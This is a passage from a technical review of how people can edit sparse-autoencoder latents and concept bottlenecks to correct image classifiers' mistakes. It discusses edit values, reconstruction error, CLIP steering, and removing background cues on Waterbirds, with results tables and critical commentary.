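A likely reason is that a concept with a large contribution matters but may already have the right value, in which case checking it uses up a correction and changes nothing. The uncertainty ranking instead prioritizes concepts whose values are more likely to be wrong, which may be why it did well on the birds.

A sensible way to choose which latent to edit is to have the computer sort the active latents by their effect on the margin, $z_j(w_{aj} - w_{bj})$, and have a person go down the list, comparing each latent's name with the picture to judge which are wrong. Computing this effect takes one multiplication per latent. Even Shin and colleagues' expected-change ranking, which runs the head about twice for every concept, takes little time compared with the expert's review.

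Sorting this way requires choosing $b$, which can be either the model's runner-up class or the class the person believes is correct. However, knowing the true class makes it easier to find an edit that "works", which complicates any measurement of success.

A list of this kind also contains only active latents, so it helps the person find concepts to remove but not concepts to add. If the model missed the sparrow altogether, "sparrow" would be at zero and contribute nothing, and the person would have to think of it unprompted.

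A person with many images to check also has to decide which ones to work on. Shin and colleagues found that a fixed number of corrections reduced the error more when they could be divided unevenly across a batch of images than when every image received the same number. When people edit latents, the margin could guide this choice, since a small edit is more likely to change a close decision. But close decisions can be correct, so people would also end up checking images that the model had classified correctly.

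### Editing in words instead of numbers

*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes direct user edits of existing bottlenecks without concept labels as "nearly infeasible". These models use hundreds or thousands of concepts, most with a nonzero and noisy score for every image, and He and colleagues think this makes it impractical for a person to find the ones worth changing.

This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, because He and colleagues had no automatic way to edit the older bottlenecks and so compared their own edited model with unedited versions of the others. There is also some evidence against it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' volunteers improved classifiers by pruning concepts that had no human labels, although they chose from a list of only ten. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the length of the list. Sparse latents help because most of them are zero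 for any given image, whereas the bottlenecks that He and colleagues had in mind score concepts by CLIP similarity, which is almost never exactly zero.

An alternative replaces the linear head with a language model that uses concept names to choose a class. For datasets without concept labels, CLIP scores every concept in a large bank, and the language model receives the names of the ten highest-scoring ones. The prompt also contains a short list of candidate classes from an ordinary linear head, some example images described by their concepts, and, optionally, the concepts most typical of each candidate. The language model needs no training for the task, and a person can correct it by typing.

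In one example, a version of the model that uses the annotated bird attributes misclassified a crested auklet as a rhinoceros auklet, partly because it predicted the wrong eye and bill colours. Stating that the eye was white and the bill orange-red corrected the answer, as did mentioning a forward-arching feather on the bird's head, which was not a concept in the bottleneck. DN-CBM has no latents specific enough for either correction.

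He et al. measured the effect of such additions by training a bottleneck on 56 of the 112 bird attributes. At test time, they supplied in words whichever of the other 56 were true of the image, and accuracy rose from 62.0% to 80.5%.

They also tested up to five edits per image on datasets without concept labels, where each edit could emphasise, remove or add one concept. The table compares the accuracy of the version built on V2C-CBM, an existing bottleneck that scores concepts with CLIP, with that of V2C-CBM's own linear head trained on the full training set.

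| Dataset | Linear head, no edits | Chat-CBM, no edits | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 72.7% | 81.3% | 96.5% |
| Food-101 | 92.7% | 78.6% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| Flower-102 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| DTD (textures) | 78.2% | 73.4% | 86.8% | 97.7% |

A second language model, rather than a person, chose the edits in this test. It knew the correct class, so it could pick concepts that pointed to the answer. The gains show that the language-based classifier responds strongly to well-chosen edits, but not how well a person would do with only the picture. Before any edits, Chat-CBM was less accurate than the linear head on all five datasets, by nearly 14 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

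A linear head ignores the names of sparse-autoencoder latents, but a language model would use them to make its prediction, so any naming error could become a classification error. It would also be impossible to calculate an edit's exact effect in advance, because nobody can work out beforehand how a language model will respond to "there is no beach". He and colleagues' approach therefore looks better suited to concepts that are defined in words from the start than to latents that are named afterwards.

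### Choosing the new value

After choosing a latent, the user has to decide what value to give it. They can set it to zero, multiply it by a factor, add or subtract a fixed amount, or replace it with a value typical of images that show the concept. In the sparrow example, these choices lead to different results.

| Edit | Waterbird | Landbird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set "beach" to zero | 0.05 | 0.30 | Landbird |
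| Halve "beach", from 0.40 to 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Waterbird |
| Subtract 0.25 from "beach", leaving 0.15 | 0.275 | 0.30 | Landbird |
| Raise "sparrow" from 0.125 to 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.75 | Landbird |

Zero is the easiest new value to justify. A sparse latent is zero on most images, so the head often received that value during training, and the user doesn't have to decide how much to remove. Setting a latent to zero also can't remove more than the latent was contributing.

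Scaling a latent by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 has $(1-\alpha)$ times the effect of setting it to zero, so the sparrow prediction changes once "beach" falls below about 42% of its original value. This could suit a person who thinks the concept is present but has too much influence on the prediction. But they can't tell from the picture whether the right factor is 0.5 or 0.3, and if they keep lowering the value until the prediction changes, they have only measured the margin. Scaling also cannot switch on a latent that is at zero.

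Adding a concept is less well defined than removing one, because zero means "absent" but no particular activation means "present". In the example, any value of "sparrow" above 0.30 makes Landbird the prediction. More generally, raising any latent that has a larger weight for $b$ than for $a$ will eventually put $b$ ahead, even if the latent has nothing to do with the picture. Correcting a prediction by raising a latent is therefore weaker evidence that the latent caused the error than correcting it by setting a latent to zero.

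Using a typical value limits this somewhat. The table assumes that "sparrow" usually reaches 0.35 in photographs of sparrows. If the usual value were 0.25, Landbird would score only 0.55, still below Waterbird, so the result depends on how one calculates the typical value. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule doesn't work well for latents that are rarely active. Averaging over only the images that activate the latent gives a usable number, but it assumes that those images show sparrows. Checking that assumption requires either concept labels or someone to look through the images.

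The on/off concepts that Shen and colleagues used avoid the problem, since "present" is always 1, but they reduce accuracy somewhat. On the standard bird data, the decision trees that read on/off values were 75.9% accurate, compared with 79.8% for the original linear head. When Shin and colleagues rounded concept probabilities to 0 or 1, the error was also higher before any corrections, but the gap closed quickly once corrections began, provided that they chose well which concepts to correct.

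Xu and colleagues compute their added amounts from data. For each class, they average the concept scores of the images that the model classifies correctly, average the scores of those it gets wrong, and take the difference:

$$d^{\,k} = \operatorname{mean}(\mathcal{R}^{k}) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathcal{W}^{k})$$

Here $\mathcal{R}^k$ and $\mathcal{W}^k$ are the concept scores of the correctly and wrongly classified images whose true class is $k$. Adding $d^{\,k}$ to the scores of a wrongly classified image moves them towards those of the correctly classified images. Xu and colleagues call this "lazy intervention". It improved ordinary bottlenecks less than their own, in which related concepts pass activation to each other, so that an edit to one spreads to its neighbours.

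This procedure is an unrealistic model of what a person would do, because it needs the true class to select the right $d^{\,k}$ and involves no judgement about what any concept means. Xu and colleagues also used the images that receive the correction to compute it. With a linear head, adding $d^{\,k}$ to every concept would give the wrongly classified images, on average, exactly the class scores of the correctly classified ones, so some success follows from how $d^{\,k}$ is computed.

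Subtracting a fixed amount can also push a ReLU latent below zero, to a value the encoder can never produce. For example, subtracting 0.30 from a latent at 0.05 gives −0.25. The head would then give every class with a positive weight on that latent a lower score than if the latent were zero. Offsets on latents should therefore stop at zero.

### What zero means

A ReLU latent is zero when the encoder finds none of the pattern the latent responds to. If the latent's name is accurate, it is reasonable to read zero as "absent", but not as "unknown". Shin and colleagues took bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly and followed the common practice of setting a concept to zero when the annotator could not see the relevant part of the bird. Corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern whose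 wings are out of view still belongs to a species with black wings, so a zero for "black wings" is evidence against the correct species.

Part of that damage is probably specific to the bird data, where the labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A latent that never detected the hidden wings would already be at zero. Even when editing latents, though, a person who cannot tell whether a concept is present should leave its value unchanged.

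Zero has a different meaning if the model standardises its concept scores before they reach the head. Standardising subtracts the average score $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$u = \frac{\ell - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\ell$ is the raw score, usually a logit. Setting $u$ to zero gives the concept its average score, and how close that is to "absent" depends on how common the concept is. Suppose the logit is −4 when a concept is absent and 2 when it is present. If half the images show the concept, the standardised scores are −1 for absent and 1 for present, and zero lies halfway between them. If one image in ten shows it, they are about −0.33 and 3, and zero is close to absent.

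De Santis and colleagues give one of the few published examples of such an edit. They trained a bottleneck layer to detect concepts that a sparse autoencoder had found in an image classifier, so a person edits that layer's outputs rather than the autoencoder's latents. One of their models sorts close-up images of skin lesions into seven classes. It wrongly classified one lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that the researchers say were not there. Setting this concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct class.

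The head in De Santis and colleagues' model takes standardised logits as input, so setting a concept to zero most likely means setting it to its level in the average image, not removing it. They do not specify whether they set the standardised or the raw logit to zero. If it was the raw logit, the edit gave the concept a probability of one half, which is even further from "absent".

The correction works under either reading. Lowering the value changed the prediction, so by the flip rule the concept must have a larger weight for basal cell carcinoma than for the correct class. Lowering the value more, until it means "absent", would further reduce basal cell carcinoma's score relative to the correct class. A person could therefore correct this mistake by changing one named concept. But this is a single image chosen as an illustration, and De Santis and colleagues do not report how many other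 errors a single edit would fix.

The meaning of zero would matter more for concepts with negative values, which De Santis and colleagues mark with the word "NOT". In another of their examples, the model correctly identifies a melanoma, and "NOT uniform light-to-medium brown pigmentation with smooth, regular borders" adds 1.03 to the melanoma score. Someone who set this concept to zero to remove it would instead raise it to the average, which would take away the 1.03.

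## Editing latents when the rest of the network still has to run

When a head takes the latents directly as input, the flip rule gives the effect of an edit in advance. An in-network edit instead encodes the activations from one layer of an existing vision model into latents, changes a latent, decodes the result back into activations and runs the model's remaining layers.

The original classifier stays in use, so nobody has to train a new head. The decoder directions also matter more, because an in-network edit adds or removes one of them. DN-CBM's concept names describe these directions, but its head never uses them. The layers after the edit are usually nonlinear, so in most cases the only way to find out what an edit does is to run them.

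### Reconstruction error

Plain decoding changes more than the chosen latent. As before, let $a$ be the activation vector, $\hat{a}$ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $d_j$ the decoder direction of latent $j$. If a person moves the latent from $z_j$ to $z'_j$, decoding gives

$$a' = \hat{a} + (z'_j - z_j)\,d_j = a + (\hat{a} - a) + (z'_j - z_j)\,d_j$$

The last term is the edit. The middle term is the reconstruction error, which enters the network even if the person changes nothing.

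The accuracy lost by replacing a layer's output with its autoencoder reconstruction varies a lot. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder called PatchSAE on the eleventh of the twelve layers in a CLIP vision transformer. When they replaced that layer's output with its reconstruction and kept every latent, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. In *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026), the same kind of replacement lowered accuracy by only 0.12%. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) saw CLIP's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet drop from 56.6% to 30.6% in their worst case. Someone who sets a "beach" latent to zero in such a model and sees the prediction change cannot tell whether the edit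 or the reconstruction error caused it.

*From Activation to Intervention* avoids the problem by keeping the original vector and adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions. If the edit multiplies the latent by $\gamma$, everything else cancels:

$$a' = a + (\gamma - 1)\,z_j\,d_j$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ leaves the vector unchanged, and setting $\gamma = 0$ removes exactly the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. To add a concept whose latent is zero, the user chooses a value $z'_j$ and adds the more general term $(z'_j - z_j)\,d_j$ to the vector.

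Visual Sparse Steering, a method by Chatzoudis and colleagues, adds the same kind of difference automatically. It amplifies every active latent and raised Tiny ImageNet accuracy to 58.1%.

Another approach keeps plain decoding but compares the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. This separates the effect of the edit from that of reconstruction error, but the model still predicts from a distorted vector, so the difference formula is better for correcting mistakes in practice.

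Even the difference formula does not change one latent and nothing else. Suppose someone encodes the edited vector again, and let $e_i$ be the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to latent $i$. The input to that latent's ReLU has changed by

$$(\gamma - 1)\,z_j\,(e_i \cdot d_j)$$

This is zero only if $e_i$ and $d_j$ are perpendicular, which cannot hold for every pair when there are more latents than dimensions. If the encoder row for "sand" points partly along the "beach" direction, removing "beach" also lowers "sand". In a bottleneck, where the head reads the latents themselves, removing "beach" would leave "sand" unchanged.

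In *From Activation to Intervention*, researchers edited patch activations, turned the result into an image with a separately trained decoder, and encoded that image again. The edited latent moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, where random movement would give about 50%. The image decoder makes its own errors, so the latents do not account for all of the shortfall.

### One patch or all of them

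A vision transformer such as CLIP's splits the image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each one. It also keeps a class token, which CLIP uses to make its prediction. A convolutional network keeps a grid of vectors. An autoencoder trained on these vectors gives each latent a separate activation at every location, so a person has to choose both which latents to edit and where to edit them.

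Editing one location suits a local mistake. If "beach" fires on a sandy wall in one corner and on a real beach elsewhere, a local edit can remove the false activation and keep the correct one. But a late layer has already mixed information between locations, so evidence from the wall may survive in neighbouring vectors. Editing every location removes more of that evidence, but also changes places where the latent was right.

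*From Activation to Intervention* takes an intermediate approach. It ranks the patches by the latent's activation and edits the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the latent's total activation, with a minimum of four patches.

The effect of a local edit also depends on how the model combines locations. If the model averages 49 locations, a change at one of them is divided by 49. In CLIP, a change to the patch tokens affects the prediction only if a later layer carries it into the class token.

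### Zeroing latents in an aircraft classifier

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the apparent meaning of a latent as a hypothesis to test. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran such tests on a classifier that sorts aircraft photographs into 70 families, such as the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A330. The classifier, a ConvNeXt-Tiny convolutional network, had a test accuracy of 92.2%.

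Its last feature layer produces a 7×7 grid of vectors with 768 numbers each. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on these vectors, and it explained 99.78% of their variance on test images. For each latent, Sharma collected the 50 test patches with the highest activation. Sharma then inspected the 100 latents whose top patches had the highest average activation and picked eight that looked recognisable and differed from one another. These responded mainly to parts of aircraft, such as landing gear, cockpits of old warplanes, passenger windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded only to its main feature; the landing-gear latents, for example, also fired near engines.

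The experiments used only each latent's top 50 patches, for a total of 400 cases. Sharma zeroed the latent either at the top location alone or at all 49 locations, decoded the result, and ran the rest of the model. Sharma compared this with the unedited reconstruction and with the same edit applied to a randomly chosen latent. In a separate test, Sharma left the latents alone and blurred either the patch itself in the photograph or the 3×3 block of patches around it. The margin in the table is the true class's score minus the highest other score.

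| Change | Drop in true-class score | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the latent at one location | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Zero a random latent everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3×3 block | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3×3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |

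Sharma concludes that the latents point to regions the classifier relies on, but that no single latent is decisive. Sharma thinks this is probably because the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over several latents and locations.

The images explain much of the zero in the last column. Patches that activate a latent most strongly tend to come from clear examples, and the model seems to have been nearly certain about most of them. If the true class has a probability of 0.9, cutting its margin by 0.113 lowers that probability by about 0.01. The average drop was below 0.001, which suggests probabilities above 0.99. Blurring lowered the average margin by almost five points, yet 78% of the predictions stayed the same. An edit that lowered the margin by only a tenth of a point was therefore very unlikely to change any of them, however well the latent matched its description.

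Zeroing a latent lowered the score much less than blurring did, and wide margins do not explain the difference. Other latents may carry the same evidence, or each latent may capture only part of the structure it seems to represent. Sharma suggests zeroing several related latents together as future work, which would show how much evidence they carry jointly.

The comparison is also uneven because blurring a 3×3 block removes everything in about a fifth of the picture, including details unrelated to the latent. The two edits gave very different results for the latent for flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring around its patches changed 54% of predictions, the most of any latent, while zeroing it everywhere lowered the true-class score by 0.012, the least of any latent, and left the average margin unchanged. The classifier clearly relied on the region, but this latent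 barely helped to tell one family from another.

The controls are weaker than they look. A latent drawn at random from 8,192 is probably inactive on most images, where zeroing it does nothing. A latent drawn at random from the active ones would have been a stronger control. A random block may cover mostly sky, so the gap between 22.0% and 4.5% partly reflects the difference between aircraft and background.

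Only average pooling and the classifier run after the edited layer, so this is a mild case of an in-network edit. Pooling alone explains much of why editing one location has such a tiny effect. The steps after the edit are also close to linear, so one could have estimated each edit's effect almost as easily as in a bottleneck.

Sharma did not try to repair any wrong predictions, which is the largest gap for someone who wants to correct mistakes. A wrong prediction often scores only slightly higher than the right one, and an edit that produces a change of 0.1 might reverse it. The zero flip rate indicates that these edits are unlikely to spoil confident predictions, but it does not measure how many errors they would fix.

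### Removing the latents that define a class

In other classifiers, removing the right latents has a large effect. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten very different classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Most classes had one dominant latent. Suppressing the latent for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and hardly affected the other classes.

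Flovik's main method permanently edits the final layer's weights, but a version that shifts the activations at inference gave a similar result. Both methods have an adjustable strength and, unlike zeroing, can remove more than the latent was contributing, which makes large effects easier to get than in Sharma's experiment. The dominant latent is also nearly a detector for the class, so suppressing it resembles deleting the class, like setting "harbor" to zero to correct a prediction of "harbor".

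A less class-specific latent responded to towers, both on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, which Flovik attributes to other evidence for churches, such as stained glass and steeples. If that is right, editing a shared concept can strongly affect one class but have little effect on another that the network can recognize from other features.

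Lim and colleagues tested removing whole groups of latents in CLIP. Their sparse autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 latents and covers every patch token as well as the class token. For each ImageNet class, they identified the latents that were active most often across its training images. They then set those latents to zero, decoded the rest, ran the final layer and measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

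Removing more of these latents sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the same number at random, or the ones most active across the whole dataset, made little difference until the number became large. With every latent set to zero, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The selected latents therefore carry information that CLIP needs to tell classes apart, and counting activations is enough to find them.

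The experiment does not show that anyone could correct CLIP's errors this way, because choosing the latents requires knowing the true class and the edit makes correct predictions wrong. Since the experiment removes latents in groups, its result is compatible with Sharma's finding that single latents had small effects.

Lim and colleagues also compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, a method that adds a few learned inputs and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. On half the classes of a flower dataset, the adaptation raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1%, yet the most active latents for each class barely changed. The two models apparently recognised the same things but connected them to the classes differently. Even a perfect name for a latent is therefore not enough to tell how much an in-network edit will change the prediction, because that also depends on the rest of the model.

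### The same edit from another autoencoder

An autoencoder retrained from a different random seed learns different latents. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) asked whether removing a latent from one autoencoder has the same effect as removing its closest counterpart from another. The vision models were DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and SigLIP, which learns from images and text, as CLIP does.

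In each of three setups, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer and sampled 128 latents from each. An algorithm paired each latent with one in every other autoencoder so that the decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall, giving 2,560 pairs per setup. Li removed each latent from all tokens, using the difference formula with $\gamma = 0$, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's final output. Removing the counterpart produced a change $\delta'$. The mismatch is

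$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over 500 images. Li counted the effect as reproduced if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A counterpart that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

| Vision model and layer | Latents | Pairs with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 41% |
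| DINOv2, layer 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the counterparts, so the successes are not accidental. But many pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder directions were both similar. Two latents can have similar directions and still be active on different parts of an image, or to different degrees. Replacing the counterpart with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's latents raised the number of successes only slightly, from 304 to 345 pairs in the worst setup.

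Comparing what the two latents add at the edited layer predicted the outcome for almost 99% of pairs, without running the later layers. In one pair it got wrong, the mismatch was 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, so the later layers had enlarged a difference that looked harmless. Li confirmed this on new images.

Although Li's experiment involves no latent names, class predictions or people, it is relevant to human editing because "the beach latent" depends on the particular trained autoencoder as much as on the vision model. Someone who has checked a set of latent names and edits would have to check them again after retraining the autoencoder, even on the same data.

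### Steering CLIP and suppressing unwanted cues

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many latents can push CLIP towards a specific concept. They fixed a latent at a very high activation, 150, on every patch and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. A latent's steerability is the sum of the squared changes in these probabilities, averaged over images. If the edit moves all the probability to $n$ words in equal shares, the score is about

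$$n \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}$$

so a score above 0.10 roughly means that the effect concentrates on fewer than ten words.

Of 12,000 latents sampled from the last layer's autoencoder, 1,322 (11%) passed this threshold. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, sending all the probability to a single word. One of the clearest was a latent for "dragon". Other latents had little effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words.

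CLIP's own neurons were steerable at a similar rate, but the autoencoder had 64 times as many units. Using a quarter of the units in the layer, Joseph and colleagues could reach about 550 words with latents and about 50 with neurons. The autoencoder's advantage therefore comes from the number of latents rather than how well each one steers.

A latent with a low score can still be useful to a person. One latent never converged on a single word, but the words it promoted most included "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which suggests a coherent concept with no exact match in the vocabulary. A high score can also mislead, because the score does not depend on whether the promoted words are related to each other or to the latent's name. The test also forces latents to extreme values, so it provides little evidence about the more common edit of setting an active latent to zero.

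Joseph and colleagues separately tested zeroing latents on cues that mislead CLIP. They split the training images by whether the cue was present. They then selected latents by activation rather than by name, taking every latent whose average activation was higher with the cue by at least some threshold. They tuned the threshold on validation images and zeroed the selected latents on every test image, making this a model-wide edit.

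The first kind of cue was writing in the image. CLIP may classify a picture of something else as a tiger if the word "tiger" appears on it. Zeroing 495 latents associated with text raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one set of such images and by less on two others. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. The edit works well, but 495 latents are far more than a person could review one at a time.

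The other two cues were blond hair, when CLIP classifies celebrities in the CelebA dataset as male or female, and the background, when it classifies birds as landbirds or waterbirds. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the model classifies least accurately. The strict setting in the table is meant to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed setting allows accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4% on validation images. Each figure comes from the best layer and autoencoder.

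| Edit | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Zero the selected latents, strict | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Zero the selected latents, relaxed | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| Zero neurons selected the same way, relaxed | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Zero random latents, relaxed | 78.9% | 22.6% |

All of these results are inflated because they come from the best of a dozen layers and several autoencoders, chosen after the fact, although the random latents were chosen the same way and barely improved. The strict gain on CelebA is also small in absolute terms. The reported accuracies differ by multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group has 180 images and that the intervention corrected a net six of them.

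The best layer to edit depended on the cue: it was in the second half of the network for hair, and layer 2 or layer 5 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suspect that diffuse features such as scenery are easier to separate early, before later layers mix them with other features. In most layers, the strict edit did not improve accuracy on the worst group of birds. Even the relaxed edit left that accuracy at 36.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

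## Removing background cues from a bird classifier

Joseph and colleagues selected latents without using the latents' names. Rao and colleagues tried to remove the same kind of background cue from DN-CBM by reading the names of its concepts and switching off the concepts whose names did not describe birds. Their experiment is the fullest example so far of people editing a sparse-autoencoder bottleneck.

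They used Waterbirds-100, a stricter version of the Waterbirds dataset. The images in both versions show birds cut out of the photographs that Koh and colleagues used and pasted onto scenes from Places. In the standard version, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest.

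In the standard training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In Waterbirds-100 all of them do, so a classifier could label every training image correctly from the background alone. The test set also includes landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

### Sorting ten names

Rao and colleagues trained the ten-concept head with a sparsity penalty of $\lambda_2 = 10$, ten times the highest value they tried on their other datasets. They sorted the ten concept names by hand.

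| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
| Waterbird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

Most of these names are easy to interpret. "Parrot" is a little odd, since the 200 species include no parrots, and the latent may respond to something like bright plumage. "Clic" may be a misprint for "cliff" or just a strange entry in the vocabulary. "Landing" could mean a jetty or a bird coming down on the water, and in the second case it describes the bird rather than the background.

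Because the head is linear and has no constant term, Landbird's lead over Waterbird is the sum of two parts:

$$m = m_{\text{bird}} + m_{\text{other}}$$

The first part, $m_{\text{bird}}$, is the amount that "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow" add to Landbird minus the amount that "gull" and "ducks" add to Waterbird. The second, $m_{\text{other}}$, is the same difference for the other five concepts. Rao and colleagues made two model-wide edits. One removed the five non-bird concepts, so that $m_{\text{bird}}$ alone decided the class, and the other removed the bird concepts and left the decision to $m_{\text{other}}$.

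| Test images | No edit | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts cut the overall error rate by 38%, from 17.2% to 10.6%. Errors fell by 53% for landbirds on water and by 32% for waterbirds on land. Accuracy fell by less than two points for each of the two combinations that appear in training, although the error rate for landbirds on land more than doubled, from 1.4% to 3.2%.

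The edit improved classification of both mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so it must have made the classifier less dependent on the background. Simply pushing predictions towards Landbird would have helped the first group but hurt the second.

### Repaired and damaged images

These are all net figures. If an edit corrects the classification of ten images and causes four others to be misclassified, errors fall by six, the same as if it had corrected six and caused no new errors.

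Rao and colleagues give only percentages, but the counts can be estimated. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) reports 5,794 images in the standard test set, with each class divided equally between the backgrounds. Rao and colleagues' overall accuracies fit a set of that size with about 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background.

| Test images | Errors before | Errors with only bird concepts | Net change |
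|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 647 | 302 | −345 |
| Waterbirds on land | 273 | 184 | −89 |
| Landbirds on land | 32 | 72 | +40 |
| Waterbirds on water | 43 | 55 | +12 |
| All | 995 | 613 | −382 |

The edit must have repaired at least 434 images, the sum of the two net falls, and damaged at least 52. The repair rate was therefore at least 44%, somewhat higher than the 38% net fall. The edit could have repaired as many as all 995 errors and introduced 613 new ones, and the published figures are compatible with anything between these extremes.

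The first edit probably made some correct predictions wrong, despite its net gains. It could only do this where the non-bird concepts had been keeping the prediction correct. For a landbird on water, "forest" and "clic" would have to outweigh "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" in a picture of a lake or the sea, which should hardly ever happen if the concept names are accurate. But when the reverse edit removed the bird concepts, the model still classified 28.5% of landbirds on water correctly, so the non-bird concepts often favoured the right class despite the scenery.

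With the test set's mix of classes, the edit raises overall accuracy only if more than about 11% of birds appear on the opposite background. In a collection where 5% do, as in the standard training set, the edit would lower accuracy by about one percentage point, because it removes background evidence that is usually correct.

### The background that remained

Even after the model was edited to use only bird concepts, its accuracy depended on the background. It correctly classified 96.8% of landbirds on land but only 86.6% of those on water. It correctly classified 91.4% of waterbirds on water and 71.3% of those on land.

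These gaps measure how much the background influences the prediction, provided the birds themselves don't differ between backgrounds. Removing every concept that Rao and colleagues had sorted as non-bird narrowed the gap from 27 points to 10 for landbirds and from 36 points to 20 for waterbirds, so more than half of the background's effect on waterbirds remained.

The "gull" and "ducks" latents may respond partly to water, or CLIP may represent a gull less clearly when it appears in a forest. Either could explain the remaining errors, and in either case the names "gull" and "ducks" don't fully describe what activates the latents. A less likely explanation is that these are the only waterbird concepts left, so a pelican or a cormorant has to activate one of them. The same two concepts were enough to classify 91.4% of waterbirds correctly on water.

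The non-bird concepts were also impure. Using them alone, the model predicted Landbird for 95.0% of landbirds on land but 71.2% of waterbirds on land. If the concepts had responded only to scenery, the two rates would have been the same. A "landing" latent that fires on birds in flight or a "beach" latent that fires on gulls could produce such a difference.

Masking pixels instead of removing concepts gave comparable results. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) evaluated a different model on 1,000 Waterbirds test images with either the background or the bird masked. Showing only the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% and hardly changed average accuracy. Showing only the background lowered average accuracy to 61.3% and worst-group accuracy to 30.3%, close to the 60.8% and 28.5% that DN-CBM scored without its bird concepts. The models differ, so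 the near match is partly luck, but removing the bird concepts seems to have affected DN-CBM much as hiding the bird would.

The pictures themselves don't make the remaining errors unavoidable. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trained the representation to ignore backgrounds and kept worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds with a 100% correlation between bird type and background. The edited DN-CBM reached 71.3%, but it needed no retraining and only a few minutes of a person's attention to ten words.

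### How much the names explain

Together, the two edits are good evidence that the concept names were useful as a group. Keeping the concepts whose names suggested birds helped specifically where the background misled the model, and removing them did severe harm in the same cases.

The results provide much less evidence about any single concept's name. Rao and colleagues always removed concepts in groups, so zeroing "beach" alone might account for most of the gain on landbirds, with "canoeing" contributing nothing. If "landing" describes a bird in flight, removing it may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Zeroing each concept separately would have taken ten more runs of a very small linear head. They also didn't compare their selection with a random one, although there are only 252 ways to keep five concepts out of ten.

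Unlike most users, the people doing the sorting knew that the dataset's makers had built it around a misleading background, so they knew what to look for. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' volunteers had no such information about their classifiers. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) also had study participants do the sorting, but used other kinds of concept bottleneck. Participants flagged concepts that seemed misleading, spurious or unrelated to the class, on Waterbirds and on a task with dogs and cats. The flagged concepts then guided retraining, so the study is more about how well people choose concepts than about the effect of an edit at test time.

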